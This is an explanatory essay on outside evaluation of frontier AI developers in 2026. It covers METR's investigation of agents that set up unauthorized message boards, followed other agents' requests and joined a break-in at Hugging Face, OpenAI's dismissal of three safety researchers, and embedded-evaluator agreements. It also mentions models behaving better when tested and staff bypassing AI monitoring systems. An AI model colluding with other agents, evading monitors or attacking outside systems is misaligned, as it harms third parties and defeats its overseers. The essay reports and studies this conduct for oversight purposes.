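Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

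OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of what the agents had done and written, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Like Turner's study of antidepressants, the investigation became more reliable once the outsiders had a fuller list of cases.

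The investigators also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. The company had limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, excluding earlier incidents during training. But several researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed other agents' requests. The investigators could not look into that training because it was out of scope, but they published both points, so others know to ask about them.

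OpenAI could have removed these remarks, because it had the right to redact anything not already public. It did limit the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own published report contained essentially no verbatim model reasoning, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

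The investigators acknowledged serious weaknesses in their investigation. They couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one.

They also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR therefore had a reason to be tactful, even though it took no fee.

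According to The Decoder, METR thinks later investigations should go further, with independent researchers trying to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

### The dismissals

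On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

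Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when.

Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his account of the call in which OpenAI fired him. He says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, with the implication that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denies sharing any.

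Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on written safety arguments, says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, such a letter could have cost them their equity. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations they knew of. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. By their account, Wang had legitimate access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department failed to act. They wrote that she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within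 minutes.

OpenAI replied publicly the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Position after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
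| Why did OpenAI fire them? | For safety advocacy or contact with outsiders; the stated reasons were pretexts | They broke its information policies more than once | Disputed |
| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI was still developing those for the investigation | Yes | Disputed |
| Was contact with METR a reason? | Korbak says OpenAI told him so | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Unclear |
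| Did Wang open an executive's email? | Yes, by accident | No public details | She admits opening it; outsiders can't confirm the circumstances |
| Who told The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor? | Not them | No public evidence | Unknown |
| Should OpenAI keep working with outside evaluators? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |

OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile. It told NPR that the misconduct went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the misconduct. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident in its comments to Fortune.

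Both sides could be partly right about the rules. OpenAI may have clearly banned sharing confidential information without deciding what METR's contact could tell METR. The August version of the written policy and Korbak's messages would probably settle the point, but OpenAI controls these records, and Korbak could face a new accusation if he published the messages. METR knows what he told it and declined to comment.

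Employers often say little in public about a dismissal, to protect privacy or because they expect a lawsuit, so OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence that the firings were pretextual. It is harder to see why the company would not give the three researchers a specific account in private, which would have revealed no secrets to anyone else. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any concerns, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing.

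The researchers' denial that they leaked the story to The Information also deserves some weight, but not much. They say they had no reason to leak it because it undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that would make models harder to monitor. This is plausible, but people accused of leaking nearly always deny it.

### Legitimate rules and frightened staff

OpenAI had good reasons to control what METR heard. It was investigating a break-in at another company while protecting an unreleased model and details that could help an attacker. It had also negotiated the scope of METR's work and the right to redact. An employee who privately told METR much more would have undermined that agreement, even with good intentions.

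The same rule can still discourage useful criticism. Suppose an engineer knows that an evaluator's data is missing a batch of test runs, but isn't sure whether saying so would be helpful or a breach of confidentiality. She may lose her job if she speaks up and has misjudged the rule, while probably nobody will ever know if she stays quiet. If she says nothing, the evaluator reports accurately on incomplete data and can't tell that anything is missing.

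The staff remarks about message boards in May and about training agents to cooperate were close to this line. Both subjects were outside the agreed investigation, and readers know about them because staff felt able to mention them. After the dismissals, an employee in the same position might reasonably answer only the question asked.

Nobody has measured whether this has happened. Korbak and coauthors say their former colleagues are afraid, but they had been outside the company for only about a week when they wrote. An internal memo sent the day before their letter assured staff that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. According to NPR, its author also said that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

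They had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations to place assessors inside the company.

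The request to preserve monitoring also affects what outsiders can investigate. Wijk and colleagues could explain why agents joined the attack because the transcripts included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. If OpenAI had built them to reason in a form people can't read, the investigators would have had to infer much more from the agents' actions and messages.

OpenAI could make the rules safer to follow by naming someone who can quickly tell employees whether they may share a fact with an evaluator. It could also have a board committee review any plan to dismiss an evaluator's main contact. The company could still fire someone who broke the rules, but the managers whose work the evaluator was examining would not decide alone.

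### Whom an employee can safely tell

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to risks such as an AI model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

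The list does not include outside evaluators invited by the company. METR is a private nonprofit, so the act would not protect an employee simply for telling it something, even if the model were dangerous. No general federal whistleblower law would protect the employee either. What an employee may say to METR depends mainly on OpenAI's own policies and its agreement with METR. The employee would therefore have clearer legal protection for telling the attorney general, whose staff may know little about the test, than for telling METR, which OpenAI had asked to study it.

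The act could still protect the employee if she had first raised the same danger with a manager. Once she showed that this report contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. Neither side's account makes clear whether the three had made qualifying reports.

Reports to regulators have the strongest protection. Besides the AI act, California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of the law. Federal securities law protects people who report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A 2016 federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. These laws are of little use if a company is doing something dangerous but legal, which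 is quite possible in a field with few binding safety rules.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would address this problem by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Companies could not use employment contracts to remove the protection. The bill covers reports to regulators, Congress or managers, but it does not list private evaluators as recipients either.

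Employees who go to the press have the least protection. Neither California's AI act nor the federal bill covers disclosures to journalists. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. The court held that the federal law protecting corporate fraud whistleblowers did not cover leaks to the media. Federal labour law protects many employees who publicly discuss their working conditions, but it would not usually cover disclosing confidential details of an unreleased model. Reporters in California can refuse to name a source without being held in contempt of court, but this doesn't help an employee whom the company identifies from its own records.

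There are good reasons to treat these recipients differently. A regulator can keep a secret and demand more evidence, while a newspaper might publish something that helps an attacker. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement is much more like the regulator in this respect. Legislators could protect employees who answer such an evaluator's questions truthfully, without protecting leaks to anyone else.

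### What employees believed in November

Employees' views can differ sharply from what their company's public documents suggest. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

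OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither response contradicted the employees' concerns.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had publicly rated the risk of its models acting against the company's wishes as "low". That rating is compatible with the Axios report, because the companies may have built stronger models since then, and because a model can be safe enough to keep under guard but not to sell to millions of people. But outsiders had little evidence to test either explanation. A model that a company never releases may not get a system card. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

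The Axios report is limited evidence about how dangerous the models are. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the safety staff, and, as with the leaks from Google, the people who talked may not be typical. Insiders can also be too pessimistic, as some at OpenAI were about GPT-2 in 2019. But the people who talked had seen tests that the public had not, and an outside evaluator can use their worries to decide which results to request first.

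## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outsiders the kind of access previously limited to employees. These embedded evaluators work inside a developer, see some of its internal data, documents or unreleased models, and publish at least part of what they find. The most important result by early December was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative.

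### What METR wanted to know

Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. If the models help enough, each generation could take less time to develop than the last, leaving less time to test it or pass laws about it. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI with little human help. Outsiders can't tell how close a company is to this point by watching its product launches, because the company may use a model internally long before selling it, or may never sell it.

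METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. The evaluators worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the staff's use of AI. They also saw measurements from the training process and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access "unprecedented".

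Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Some of the most useful data were the dates when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. Anthropic shared these dates with METR, which could then put models that never went on sale on the same timeline as the public ones.

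### About twice as fast

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed among the test tasks. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: the index may have understated the earlier Anthropic models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

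The unreleased models made a real difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old pace. Newer internal models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible. But Anthropic had progressed fairly slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was.

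After considering other evidence too, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to other kinds of work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

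METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. On the simplest interpretation, the company's pace had doubled, and without AI it would have been 1.2 times the old pace. METR called this split substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

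Staff reported a much bigger change in their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's messaging tool, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Both figures can be right, because a researcher who writes code in an hour may still wait days for a training run. Suppose the tasks AI makes 12 times faster used to take 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time.

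### A number that Anthropic rounded down

METR's access also exposed a discrepancy that readers of the public report could not have found. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

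The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but Ziman would not have called it the whole truth. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic speedup as a warning sign. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

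### The evidence readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR used both rights, and it disclosed at the top of its report that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. Later in the report, it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the removed information.

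The accounts by Brinsa and Mowshowitz show how this affects METR's main claims.

| METR's claim | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | The trend and METR's alternative assumptions | Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models |
| The overall pace has roughly doubled | The benchmark analysis | Other evidence that METR weighed with it |
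| AI causes about 80% of the speedup | Remarks from interviews and the staff polls | Some of the evidence against other explanations |
| Nothing in sight would stop a further speedup | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The last claim is probably the most important for anyone deciding whether to regulate this research, and readers can test it the least. A bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas, holds up the whole process even when everything else gets faster. If METR overlooked one, an economist or a chip engineer might normally spot the mistake, but here they have nothing to examine.

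Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

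This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies can offer. METR was investigating whether AI research is moving dangerously fast, and details of what makes it fast could help others catch up. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google, and as with the GPT-4 report, outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular cut. McCandlish is also in an awkward position to defend the redactions, because he is one of the two people who make the final decision on the company's risk reports and he owns many of its shares.

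METR could have helped by assessing the redactions. In its review of the 2025 pilot report, it had called Anthropic's cuts small, accurately marked and reasonable. This time it recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its own judgment "much more than would be ideal". This shows that METR was uncomfortable, but not how much of the missing material, if any, it thought Anthropic could safely have released.

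Withholding evidence does less harm when its meaning is obvious. If METR had reported a thermometer reading, readers would lose little by not seeing the thermometer. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Organized skepticism normally helps most with this kind of evidence, because people with different training notice different things. Anthropic and METR have instead delegated that skepticism to a handful of evaluators, and the rest of the scientific community has to judge the evaluators without seeing the evidence.

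People have already drawn different conclusions from the gap. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it was allowed to make only part of its argument publicly, and that the full case for a speedup is stronger. A sceptic could reply that a few people who spent eleven weeks among excited employees may have given ambiguous evidence too much weight. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, so the evidence apparently changed their minds, which offers some reassurance.

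It is hard to tell which answer Anthropic would have wanted, much harder than with a drug company and its trial. A doubling of the pace alarms people who fear losing control of AI, but it may also attract investors, and METR published on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Other people could still see the evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should ask for the full report. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted passages after a fixed period. Measurements that would help a competitor today may not help it in two years, when its own models are better, but outsiders could still use them to check whether METR had interpreted them correctly.

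### Before the evaluators moved in

AI companies used to give a nearly finished model to a few outside experts for testing shortly before its release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's testing programme to GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams looked at dangers such as hacking, deception and help with laboratory work, and chose their own methods. They could find flaws in the model they received but could not see how the company had trained it or what other models it was using internally.

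METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing was not an adequate way to manage AI risks. The same caveat applies to its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a summary of which it published on 26 June 2026. Within weeks, Sol and other models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A pre-release test of Sol alone could not have covered the research model that OpenAI mainly blames for the break-in, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

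The British organization Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people supervising them, drew this lesson in September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that the behaviour behind the break-in arose in development long before external tests take place. It also argued that a model's safety depends partly on the company around it, for instance on whether the company monitors every place where the model is running. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo had an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, because it wants to become one, but the Hugging Face incident supports that conclusion well.

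METR had run a broader exercise in the spring, assessing companies rather than particular products. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals without waiting for a launch. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

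A company could also withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part, and the public report left out some claims unflattering to the companies. These terms create the problem that Turner and colleagues found in antidepressant trials. Companies with the worst results have the most reason to drop out, so those that remain may look better than the industry as a whole. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many companies began. Still, the four fierce competitors might well have refused to share unreleased models without these terms.

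Some shorter visits produced results that depended less on interpretation. METR reported that in March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks trying to bypass Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. In October METR announced that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had successfully done the same at OpenAI. A developer can confirm such a weakness by repeating the attack, so it doesn't matter much whether the attacker is friendly to the developer. Finding no weaknesses would have been weaker evidence, since a real attacker might have more than three weeks.

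### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

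Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. The assessment of AI research was already under way by then, and the cuts to it were not narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

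OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organizations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Each has its own agreed scope, and all four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's protocols also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods, which generally stop people from moving directly between jobs where their loyalties might conflict.

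Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the agreement in unusual detail. Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developer wanted.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the November assessment; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 |
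| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools; Anthropic could decline requests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask to remove non-public information |
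| Unreleased models | METR published trends that included them | Transluce may not publish results about models used only internally |
| Right to describe limits | METR may disclose that redactions affected its findings | Transluce may disclose refused requests and how the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay at OpenAI. Six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether people could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

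That right is one of the best features of these agreements. If Transluce asks for a set of transcripts and OpenAI refuses, readers will know the transcripts exist and that the conclusions don't account for them. A public list of refused requests would help others ask the kind of question that got METR a fuller set of transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is much harder to defend. OpenAI will let Transluce study at least one such model. If Transluce finds that the model deceives its supervisors, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, but Transluce can't make the finding public. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was also internal. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep an unreleased model's abilities secret, but a finding about deception need not reveal much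 about them.

Talking to employees is also harder at OpenAI than Altman's promise suggested. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations really seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. She said employees are the people who "tell you what you're missing."

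OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. A junior employee with a worry may still be reluctant to involve the company in the conversation, especially after OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact that autumn.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible organizations, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the promise.

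Developers do have reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

### Whether chosen critics can be independent

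METR takes no fees from developers. It is funded by donations, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore depends less on a developer's goodwill financially than a consulting firm with one big client would. However, its independence also depends on its donors, and Anthropic's staff have pledged billions of dollars in shares to charity.

METR also benefits from free use of companies' models, which it says it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It depends more on access to information, since it could not have written its November assessment without Anthropic's data. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially or operationally, but anyone who studies a closed company depends on it for information.

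In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

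METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but the coin-jar experiment gives little reason to think that disclosure solves the problem. The ties exist partly because few people can do this work. Someone who understands how frontier models learn has probably studied or worked with people who build them. Medicine has the same difficulty with specialists in rare diseases. A total ban on social ties would leave METR with independent assessors who were easy to fool.

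METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to the companies it evaluates. It caught the missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey, told readers that the evidence in one risk report was inadequate, and put the redactions at the top of its November assessment. But the record includes only what METR chose or was able to publish, so readers can't see any criticisms it softened to preserve a relationship.

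Gyges's objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and METR could do little more than announce it. The announcement would embarrass the company, particularly now that it has public shareholders. Whether embarrassment is enough to deter the company depends on how bad the hidden result is. A company might tolerate a critical report on a survey of sixteen people but still end the evaluators' access if they were about to report something that could make it lose the right to sell its best model.

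The company's power to choose its critics also strains universalism. Anthropic picked METR, and OpenAI must approve each person whom Transluce sends. OpenAI can screen these people for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which seems reasonable, but outsiders won't know whom it turned away or why. Anthropic was among Goodfire's investors in 2025, so OpenAI has also admitted a company with financial links to a competitor. Those links might make Goodfire less likely to flatter OpenAI, but not necessarily fairer.

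The redactions strain universalism further, because they leave readers to rely almost entirely on METR's reputation. A less famous group could do equally careful work on the same data and persuade hardly anyone. One modest remedy is a common form for describing the conditions of an assessment, so that readers can compare evaluators by the same criteria. Transluce will use one called AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

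Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks, where they read loan files and talk to staff year-round. The comparison is fair as a description of daily work, but bank examiners have powers that METR lacks. A bank can't choose or dismiss them, the law entitles them to see its records, and they can order it to change its practices.

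METR's arrangement is better in one respect, because METR publishes its findings while bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious problems but had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them.

Financial auditors may be a closer comparison, since a company chooses its own auditor. But since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American auditors of public companies have had inspectors who can read the working papers behind an audit. Nobody inspects METR's working papers, and OpenAI's four evaluators don't fill this gap, because each has a different task and none will repeat another's work. Anthropic could ask a second team, under the same confidentiality rules, to interpret the redacted evidence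 on AI research before learning METR's conclusions. If the two teams disagreed, the public would know how much the answer depended on who interpreted the evidence.
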